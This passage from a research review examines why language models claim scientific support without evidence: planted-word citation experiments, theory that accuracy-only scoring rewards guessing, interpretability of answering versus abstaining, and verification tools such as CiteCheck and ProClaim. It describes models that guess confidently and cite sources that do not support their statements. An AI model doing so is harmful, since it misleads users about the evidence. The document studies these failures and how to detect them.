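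Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence, because checking only whether the passage is among the citations would then find it every time, even without planted words.

When words were planted in relevant passages that the model had not cited, the model moved its citation to those passages for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third such set, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. Like the older figure, these rates measure how easily a citation moves, not how many untouched citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage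 now contains some of the answer's words.

The study tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding it mainly for right answers. None did significantly better than the original model on any set of questions, and one did significantly worse on web text, at 5.9%. On the first set of Wikipedia questions, their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so a smaller improvement is still possible. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

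The rewards explain the result fairly well, since none of them depended on whether the agent cited the passage it used. None of the planting experiments used research papers, so the rate for scientific abstracts is unknown, and the three- to fivefold difference between Wikipedia questions and web text makes it hard to guess.

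## Explanations from training and from inside the model

Researchers have looked for the causes of unsupported statements in how developers train and score models and in the computations inside the models. None of this work directly tests models' statements that the literature supports a finding, but it helps explain why a model without a relevant study to draw on may still answer "supported", and why its citation may be wrong.

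### Guessing after pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (*pretraining*) and then adjust its behaviour with further training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true.

They compare writing with an easier task, in which a classifier decides whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training text and are true, and the other half are random false statements. Any language model can act as this classifier by accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

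err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_c is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements account for. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

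The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, while the model gives a probability above 1/|E| to any false statement that the classifier accepts. True statements that the classifier rejects also count double. A model with a small δ must give about the same total probability to all the statements the classifier rejects, most of which are false, as the rejected true statements have in real text.

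Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. The right date makes up half the test, so the classifier's error rate, err_c, is 0.5. With δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

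Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern a model could learn. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts the model has seen once is used to estimate how many it has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many species in a sample occur only once, many others are probably missing from it. The facts the model gets wrong are therefore not necessarily the ones it has seen once. The full formula subtracts 2/|E|, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays and a billion examples, the first and last terms are about half a percentage point each, so the minimum is about 19% if δ is negligible.

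The theory explains invented details better than it explains wrong verdicts about whether a finding is supported. It applies best to questions with many possible wrong answers, such as who wrote the study that supports a finding, or how many patients it had. A choice between "supported" and "not supported" has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the first formula guarantees no minimum error rate. For multiple choice, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt, where C is the number of options and opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier built from that type of model could reach. With two options, this reduces to err ≥ opt, which does not predict any particular rate of wrong verdicts.

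Rarity in training text does not easily explain why models invent references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that few publications should appear only once in training text, since personal websites, CVs and other papers all mention them. Models have often invented references anyway. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often references appear in training text. A paper's detailed results probably appear less often than its title. For instance, a hippocampal measurement in one subgroup of patients may appear in only one table.

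Real training text also contains errors, which can add to the ones a model makes itself. A model trained on the papers Greenberg mapped could repeat the belief about beta-amyloid in muscle without inventing anything.

### Scores that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

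Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, the expected score for answering is

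p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

If a model answers with confidence p, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold. Answering is better than abstaining, which scores 0, if this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. For example, a model that is 70% confident that the literature supports a finding, and 30% confident that it does not, should say that it does only if the threshold is below 70%.

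| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "supported" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | supported |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | supported |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | uncertain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | uncertain |

"Not supported" would score lower than "supported" in every row. (The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

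In this table, "uncertain" means that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In tests such as MedEvidence, a similar answer can be correct because the studies themselves are inconclusive. Suppose "uncertain" earns 1 point when it is correct and 0 otherwise. Let s be the model's confidence in "supported" and u its confidence that the literature is inconclusive. "Supported" then has a higher expected score than "uncertain" only if s > t + (1 − t)u. With s = 0.6, u = 0.3 and t = 0.5, s would have to exceed 0.65, so the model should answer "uncertain" even though s is twice u.

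Penalizing errors can reverse a ranking of models. On the nuclear physics claims in ProClaim-eval, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when errors aren't penalized. With a penalty of 1, Gemini scores −0.31 (0.31 − 0.62) and Sonnet, which abstained on nearly every claim, scores 0.05. Sonnet scores higher at any threshold above about 0.3.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is realistic. The 2025 paper reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after further training.

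In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the way answers are scored affects the case for using a simple safeguard. Four models answered the SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether their two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system replaced them with "I don't know".

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
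|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point. The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the gain was partly by design, because the system then picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

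Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the prompt stated the rule, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections to the theory

A model that finds the right paper through search does not have to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Searches for scientific evidence often fail, as they did for many of the articles on the Spanish plume.

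*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web summary of the theory, argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain, contrary to what some writers have claimed. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and arithmetic problems and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would be of little use to a scientist with a new finding, so the important question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of errors.

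Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and treat all errors as equally serious. This matters for statements about scientific support, because a vague one can get a good grade under these categories, just as it can in a citation audit. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated thresholds well may still guess in ordinary use.

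The theory also lacks a direct test of its main causal claim. Kalai and colleagues show that common scores reward guessing and that developers publish those scores, but they did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether their guessing changed. Although three of the four researchers are current or former OpenAI employees, the paper includes no data from the company's own training.

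### Parts of a model that favour answering or abstaining

Studying a model's internal computations requires access to its weights, so researchers mostly use small open models. They also usually give the model the documents. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models, or for models that state without documents whether the literature supports a finding.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which mainly adds knowledge from training. The model adds their outputs together, so researchers can estimate how much each part contributes to predicting a particular next word.

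In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to study why models answer questions that have no answer. They tested ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. Some questions had no known answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before the first word of each response, they took the model's score for the most likely word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the score for the most likely other word. A positive difference indicated that the model was about to answer, and the sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

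When one answerable and one unanswerable question are picked at random, the difference is larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over models and datasets. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could answer, but they still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

To find which parts of a model make it answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block. They adjusted the gates so that the model answered answerable questions and abstained on the others, then pushed all the gates towards open or closed. The parts whose gates resisted this push make up the "circuit", which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's parts (median 5.2%). Parts that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers. Parts that favour abstaining tended to be in later layers and were often too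 weak to reverse the effect of the earlier ones.

The researchers then amplified the output of each group up to threefold.

| Change to the model | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplified the parts that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplified the parts that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the abstention parts cut false commitments by a third, but false abstentions rose by almost the same number of percentage points. The two error rates add up to about 61% or 62% in the first two rows. Amplification therefore made the models more reluctant to answer in general, but hardly any better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Even amplifying the abstention parts to a thousand times their normal strength did not eliminate false commitments.

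The names of the two groups also oversimplify what their parts do. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that favour answering, 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. Those parts seem to help the model tell which questions are answerable, as well as pushing it to answer.

A small classifier that used the contributions of the circuit's parts worked better than amplifying the circuit. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The accuracy figures imply that false commitments fell only to about 25%, so most of the gain came from questions that the models had needlessly declined.

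These experiments cover only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so they do not explain why a model gives a wrong verdict on a well-studied finding. The measurement also stops before the first word of the response, but a phrase such as "in line with earlier work" often comes much later.

### How a model attaches a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the choice to add a citation in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

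The choice of whether to cite depended on many attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Disrupting one head removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. An important early step was matching names. When the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for Uganda's capital, the model's internal values marked "Uganda" as a name that appeared in both. Later layers used this mark as an input to the choice.

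If other models work the same way, they could cite a passage about the hippocampus in depression because it contains the right names, regardless of what it reports about first-episode patients. The finding also fits the experiments in which planting a few words moved a citation to another passage.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose its citation separately from its answer. They note that the internal values at the answer word were not among the strongest influences on the citation. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but they have not demonstrated it, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer and so cannot say how far the two processes overlap.

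Adjusting the parts they found did change the model's citations. Amplifying those parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On questions that required several documents, the same 20% increase raised the share of responses with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all responses still had wrong or incomplete citations.

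Signals inside a model can also help to detect bad citations. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write reports from up to 15 documents. They call a citation hallucinated if the cited document does not support the sentence. The documents all existed, so these errors are failures of claim support. A third, larger Llama model judged 93 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 301 citations to be hallucinated, and 107 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 572.

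The researchers measured four signals as the model wrote each citation number:

- how well the citation matched the source text that the model was attending to
- how much attention went to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information
- how strongly the feed-forward blocks changed the model's internal state
- whether the attention heads and feed-forward blocks pushed in the same direction

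The feed-forward blocks contributed more when citations were correct. Earlier work had attributed hallucination to too much reliance on stored knowledge, but here stored knowledge seemed to reinforce what the model had read. The fourth signal, agreement between the two pathways, was less consistent. It was higher for correct citations in the smaller model, but in the larger one the direction depended on which statistical classifier the researchers used.

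For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best detector caught 69% of the hallucinated citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were hallucinated. It ranked a hallucinated citation as more suspect than a correct one 73.7% of the time. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word did so 67% of the time, so the four signals improve on that measure but are far from a reliable check.

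### Right answers with missing sources

A model can also answer correctly but cite only some of the documents the answer depends on. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa and another reports the date of a coup there, so a reader needs both to check the answer.

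Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models about 20 documents per question and calculated the share of the necessary documents that each model cited. The table includes only questions that the model answered correctly.

| Model | One document states the answer | One document implies yes or no | Chain of two to four documents | Questions on invented news, mostly needing two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
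| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

All but the smallest models cited a single source almost perfectly, and every model did worse when the evidence was spread over several documents. Even GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, left out 13% of the necessary documents in the chains. A claim that a finding is "consistent with previous studies" refers to several documents by definition, and often to many more than four.

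Some of the sources a model leaves out of its citations may still have influenced its answer. In tests on six open models, Buchmann and Gurevych chose citations by combining the model's attention to each document with its written citations and a conventional search method. This improved the results by at least 5% on average over the written citations alone. Attention by itself worked less well when the answer required complex reasoning.

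### Phrases learned apart from their sources

Scientific papers are full of phrases such as "consistent with previous studies". A model trained on them may learn where such a phrase belongs in a discussion of results without learning when it is true. This hypothesis fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues well. The phrase is a regular pattern, like spelling, which models learn easily. Which studies support a particular finding is closer to an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, which is harder for them to learn.

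The evidence for this is indirect. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026) describes training six small models to write answers with numbered citations, first in English and then in Hindi. Pandya reports that the models carried the format over to Hindi and concludes that citing is a structural skill independent of language. But the Hindi training examples also contained citations, so the models could have learned the format again from them. Numbered citations also differ from a bare reference to "previous studies" because they point to documents that the reader can open.

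Human preferences could strengthen the habit, because developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer confident text. Dassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations increased readers' trust, and the number of citations influenced readers even when the sources did not support the claims. Raters might respond to the phrase "previous studies" in the same way, or they might mark an answer down for naming no source. The research on visible citations doesn't show which is more common.

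Kalai and colleagues mention a simpler habit, overusing "Certainly" at the start of answers. Developers can correct it with a single test, because removing the word hardly affects a model's other scores. Unsupported uses of "consistent with previous studies" would be harder to correct, because the phrase is sometimes true and useful.

Researchers could test this conjecture by asking models to write short discussions of findings with strong published support and of findings with none, such as the 221 brain-imaging claims for which Wei and colleagues found no direct evidence. If the phrase appeared about equally often in both groups, the models would probably be using it as a convention of scientific writing. If it appeared mainly with the supported findings, it would reflect at least some knowledge of the literature. To measure the influence of raters, researchers could show them pairs of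 answers that are identical except that one contains the phrase.

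## How to check a support statement against real publications

Checking a support statement means finding the publications that bear on the finding and comparing them with the statement. To get reliable labels for the SIGNOR claims in ProClaim-eval, Ai and colleagues gave three experts a written protocol. The experts split each claim into its parts, looked up both proteins and any similar names, searched the literature, judged the experiments and gave a verdict with reasons. The procedure below extends that protocol with a definition of direct evidence, a check for retractions and a record of the search.

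1. Restate the finding as a claim that an experiment could show to be false.
2. Before searching, write down what would count as direct evidence for the claim and against it.
3. Search for support and for contradiction with separate queries, and save the queries, databases and date.
4. Confirm that each paper exists and that no journal has retracted it.
5. Copy out the exact passage that bears on the claim, and note where it is in the paper.
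6. Compare the conditions of each study with those of the claim.
7. Combine the papers by counting independent experiments, not mentions.
8. Report the verdict together with the search that produced it.

### A worked example: "CSK directly activates SRC"

This claim comes from ProClaim-eval, where its label is REFUTE. SRC is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and too much SRC activity contributes to many cancers. CSK, short for C-terminal Src kinase, is another kinase. The claim has two testable parts: that CSK acts on SRC with no other protein in between ("directly"), and that this makes SRC more active ("activates"). The first part is true, so a hasty reader could accept the whole claim after finding a paper that reports direct contact, even though that finding supports only the first part.

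An experiment that brings CSK and SRC together and measures SRC's activity would give direct evidence, supporting the claim if that activity rises and contradicting the claim if it falls. A correlation between CSK levels and SRC activity in tumours would be indirect evidence, since other proteins could cause it.

The search needs several names for the same protein and the same site. Older papers call Src p60c-src. *Cross-Talk between Wnt Signaling and Src Tyrosine Kinase* explains that the site where CSK attaches a phosphate is Tyr527 in chicken Src and Tyr530 in human Src. CSK also has a close relative, CHK, whose results a reader could mistake for CSK's. Using these names, the researcher searches once for activation and once for inhibition.

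A search can fail because of how the query is worded. When Ai and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for full sentences about nuclear states, 83 of 85 searches returned no paper. They searched for the nuclide's name and "isomer half-life" instead.

The researcher confirms that a paper exists by comparing its title, authors and year with a database record, then checks the publisher's page for a retraction notice. A chatbot's opinion of the paper can't replace these checks. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a 2025 study in which Mike Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or disputed articles and asked it to rate each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern about the article's reliability. When the team asked whether specific claims from retracted articles were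 true, ChatGPT said they were true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time. Newer models with search may do better, but checking the publisher's page takes less than a minute.

The next step is to extract the passages. The abstract of *CSK* (1991), an early paper on the enzyme, describes a kinase that "can specifically phosphorylate the negative regulatory site of p60c-src". A phosphate at a negative regulatory site makes the protein less active, so this passage suggests that the kinase inhibits SRC. However, it doesn't meet the definition of direct evidence because it reports only where the phosphate goes, not how SRC's activity changes.

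Advani, Lim and colleagues (2017) made the missing measurement in *Csk-homologous kinase (Chk) is an efficient inhibitor of Src-family kinases*. They mixed purified SRC with increasing amounts of CSK or CHK and tested how well SRC could phosphorylate a short peptide. They describe both proteins as inhibitors of SRC, with CHK much more efficient than CSK in this test.

In the same paper, both CSK and CHK increased the amount of phosphate at Tyr416, a site where phosphate makes SRC more active. Someone who quoted only that result could cite a real paper for "CSK activates SRC". But when the researchers used a disabled form of SRC that cannot phosphorylate anything, CSK added phosphate only at Tyr527, so SRC itself presumably added the phosphate at Tyr416. Advani and colleagues suggest that CSK helps SRC molecules pair up and phosphorylate each other, but they did not test this.

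These experiments used purified proteins and a shortened form of SRC, so it matters how comparable they are to experiments in cells. Advani and colleagues found that SRC was overactive in colorectal cancer cells that lack CHK, even though active CSK was present. This suggests a limit on how far CSK can inhibit SRC, but it does not show that CSK activates SRC. A likely explanation, from Sun and Ayrapetov (2023) in *Dissection of the catalytic and regulatory structure-function relationships of Csk*, is that phosphate at the activating site overrides the effect of phosphate at the inhibitory one. According to *The Tyrosine Kinase Csk Dimerizes through Its SH3 Domain*, switching SRC off completely also requires removing the activating phosphate.

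When combining papers, a researcher should not count reviews as new experiments. Two reviews, one by Sun and Ayrapetov and the other titled *Regulation, targets and functions of CSK*, describe CSK as inactivating SRC, but neither reports a new measurement. Counting them as evidence would repeat the amplification that Greenberg found in the beta-amyloid literature. Reviews are still useful for finding experiments. Sun and Ayrapetov, for example, point to a crystal structure of CSK and SRC bound together, which is the best evidence for the word "directly".

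The verdict is "refuted", because CSK acts directly on SRC but inhibits it. The verdict would be the same under the LLMpedia rule, because it rests on contrary evidence rather than a failure to find support. A full report would add the passages, the databases, both sets of queries and the date. It would also mention the Tyr416 result, so that readers who later find it know the checker considered it.

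### Checking that a reference exists

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, automated the check that a cited paper exists. CiteCheck splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, looks for the paper in arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then searches the web if those fail. It scores the similarity of two titles as 100 × (1 − d/n), where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and n is the length of the longer title. For example, a 60-character title with three wrong letters scores 95.

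Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the reference with the best match and gives a score from 0 to 10. CiteCheck labels a reference "exact" at 7.25 or above, "minor" (a real paper with wrong details) from 1.25 up to 7.25, and "major" (probably invented) below that. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model call reviews the case.

To test CiteCheck, the researchers collected 982 real physics references. They left 356 unchanged, had GPT-4o mini introduce wrong details into 300, and had it replace the other 326 with invented papers. They used 190 to choose the two cutoffs and the other 792 for the test. CiteCheck labelled 88.9% of the 792 correctly. The table shows how often general models labelled them correctly when asked directly.

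| Model | Without search | With web search | With web search and 27 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 64.8% | 73.7% | 78.0% |

CiteCheck scored an F1 of 98.3 out of 100 at recognising invented papers, but only 81.7 on real papers with wrong details. The first score may not hold for other references, because every original reference in the test was to a work that can be found online, and 85% were on arXiv. The test therefore could not measure how often CiteCheck would label a real paper from a poorly indexed journal as invented. None of the three labels shows whether a paper has been retracted or whether it supports the claim, so a reference marked "exact" still needs both checks.

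### Checking a claim against one paper

Once the right paper is open, software can pick out the relevant sentences and judge whether they support the claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, November 2026) compared an *entailment model* with three open language models on this task. The entailment model was a small model trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The language models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

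The test had 2,035 claims, each paired with one source text. Software ranked the sentences in each text by R = 0.9S + 0.1B, where S measures similarity in meaning and B measures shared words, both from 0 to 1. For 94.0% of a separate set of 166 claims, the top five sentences included at least one that annotators had marked as evidence. The figure was 93.4% when ranking by meaning alone and 92.8% when ranking by shared words alone, so combining the two helped only slightly.

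All the models read the same five sentences and answered "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The researchers also tried a cautious rule, which accepted "support" or "contradict" only when the language model and the entailment model both gave that answer, and otherwise returned "not enough evidence".

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 75.4% |
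| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Entailment model | 37.4% | – |

The entailment model did worse than always answering "not enough evidence", which would have scored 50.4%. Much of the problem came from how the researchers combined its ratings. They compared the total weight for "support" with the total for "contradict" and ignored "neither". In one case, "neither" had 97% of the weight, but "support" had about 55% of the remaining 3%, so the verdict was "support". On the 448 claims from SciFact, all labelled "support" or "contradict", the entailment model was 74% accurate, about as good as the language models (70% to 78%).

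The cautious rule, which changes the verdict to "not enough evidence" whenever Qwen3 and the entailment model disagree, corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The two models agreed on 31% of claims, and on those the verdict was right 91% of the time. A person short of time could therefore check the disagreements first instead of applying the rule.

These accuracy figures may be too high. All the contradicted claims came from SciFact, and all the claims without enough evidence came from another dataset, so a model could score higher by responding to differences in style between the two. The test also gave each claim a single source. In the CSK example, a system that reads sentences one at a time could easily misjudge the Tyr416 result, which makes sense only alongside the activity measurements.

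### ProClaim and the decision to stop searching

Software for consensus verification must also decide when it has read enough. To study that decision, Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, an agent (a language model that can run searches and other tools by itself). ProClaim stores its evidence in a file outside the text the model is processing. This file, which they call the *evidence state*, lists the papers found and short facts from each, with a source and a label of "support", "refute" or "neutral" for every fact.

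ProClaim first splits the claim into as many as five parts and searches PubMed, Semantic Scholar or both. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracts facts from the full text where it is available and from the abstract otherwise. Software then removes papers that yielded only neutral facts, and a judge scores whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, ProClaim searches for what is missing. In symbols,

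s_{t+1} = U(s_t, R(c, s_t)),

where s_t is the evidence state after round t, R retrieves papers for claim c in light of what the state already contains, and U adds the results. The search stops when the judge's score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. Before the last round, fewer than three papers never count as sufficient.

The judge is a small neural network that Ai and colleagues trained on 279 claims from another dataset. For the training labels, they measured conflict as the number of papers on the smaller side divided by the total on both sides, and called the evidence insufficient if this fraction was at least 0.5. But the fraction cannot exceed 0.5, so only an exact tie met this threshold. Five papers for a claim and four against it give 0.44, which counted as sufficient. Whatever the score, a person should treat such a literature as disputed.

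Ai and colleagues compared ProClaim with six other systems on all 718 claims. PaperQA2 and OpenScholar are tools for answering questions from scientific papers, and FIRE is a fact-checking system. ReAct is a simple method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. Claude Code and Codex are general agents known mainly for programming. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of claims on which the system agreed with the label, and the second is the percentage on which it gave a wrong verdict or failed. The system abstained on the rest.

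| System | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI | NUBASE | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProClaim | 80 / 8 | 78 / 17 | 72 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 66 / 20 |
| Codex | 86 / 10 | 74 / 23 | 79 / 11 | 19 / 22 | 57 / 15 |
| Claude Code | 83 / 13 | 74 / 21 | 82 / 8 | 22 / 13 | 55 / 12 |
| PaperQA2 | 71 / 18 | 70 / 22 | 79 / 8 | 19 / 48 | 69 / 14 |
| ReAct | 78 / 12 | 70 / 22 | 74 / 10 | 18 / 11 | 55 / 6 |
| FIRE | 75 / 19 | 50 / 36 | 73 / 18 | 8 / 80 | 70 / 23 |
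| OpenScholar | 36 / 6 | 50 / 18 | 22 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 1 |

Repeated searching clearly helped. On ConnectomeDB, Sonnet had agreed with 53% of the labels closed-book and 48% when given five abstracts, while most of the systems that kept searching reached 70% or more. ProClaim had the highest agreement on ConnectomeDB and NUBASE. It ranked below Codex and Claude Code on SIGNOR and below FIRE and PaperQA2 on the NASA claims, and on ExTRI it ranked above only OpenScholar. It also gave more wrong verdicts than Claude Code on ExTRI and the NASA claims.

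Across all claims, ProClaim's answers matched 73% of the labels, compared with 68% each for Claude Code and Codex. About three-quarters of that lead comes from the 85 NUBASE claims, where the two general agents abstained more than half the time. ProClaim's main model also processed 1.8 to 7 times as much input per claim as Claude Code or Codex, so the comparison does not show that its design is better for the same amount of computing.

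Other tests by Ai and colleagues better isolate the effect of the design. They gave Sonnet the papers that ProClaim had found for 200 claims, in different forms. Sonnet agreed with the label on 77% of claims when it read the extracted facts, 70% when it read full texts where available, and 65% when it read abstracts. A list of passages with their sources therefore seems to help a model, as it does a person, although a fact that the smaller model extracts wrongly can also lead to a wrong verdict.

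The stopping rule also affected the results. On the same 200 claims, ProClaim reached 77% with its trained judge deciding when to stop and 65% when it always ran all four rounds. It reached 70% with a judge that gave random scores, so part of the trained judge's advantage over the four-round rule may not come from judging the evidence well.

### SciTrue and its human evaluation

ProClaim returns a verdict with a list of evidence. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) focuses on making every step easy for a reader to inspect. A user enters a claim, and SciTrue retrieves up to 15 articles from Semantic Scholar. GPT-4o picks out the most relevant sentence in each article and labels it as supporting or refuting the claim, either fully or under certain conditions. It also notes the assumptions, such as a small sample or a study in mice, and whether the sentence reports a main finding or only background.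 The user sees a summary in which each statement links to its source passage.

Tan and colleagues evaluated three systems on 60 claims written by language models, such as "School uniforms reduce bullying and misbehaviour". They used five articles per claim, which gave 300 attributions for each system. Two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in science opened the sources and answered yes-or-no questions. They agreed on 90% of their answers and settled the rest by discussion.

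| Share of attributions that passed | SciTrue | GPT-4o search preview | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is an academic paper | 94.2% | 48.2% | 43.8% |
| The source contains what the system attributes to it | 96.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| The system identifies the context and assumptions correctly | 95.3% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| The citation count or impact factor is right | 92.8% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

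The scoring made some of these gaps larger. If an attribution failed the second question, the form also automatically failed it on the last two. Among attributions that passed the second question, the systems identified the context correctly in about 99%, 73% and 64% of cases. SciTrue is still well ahead, but by less than in the table. The comparison in the last row is even less equal, because SciTrue collects citation data from a database as part of its normal operation.

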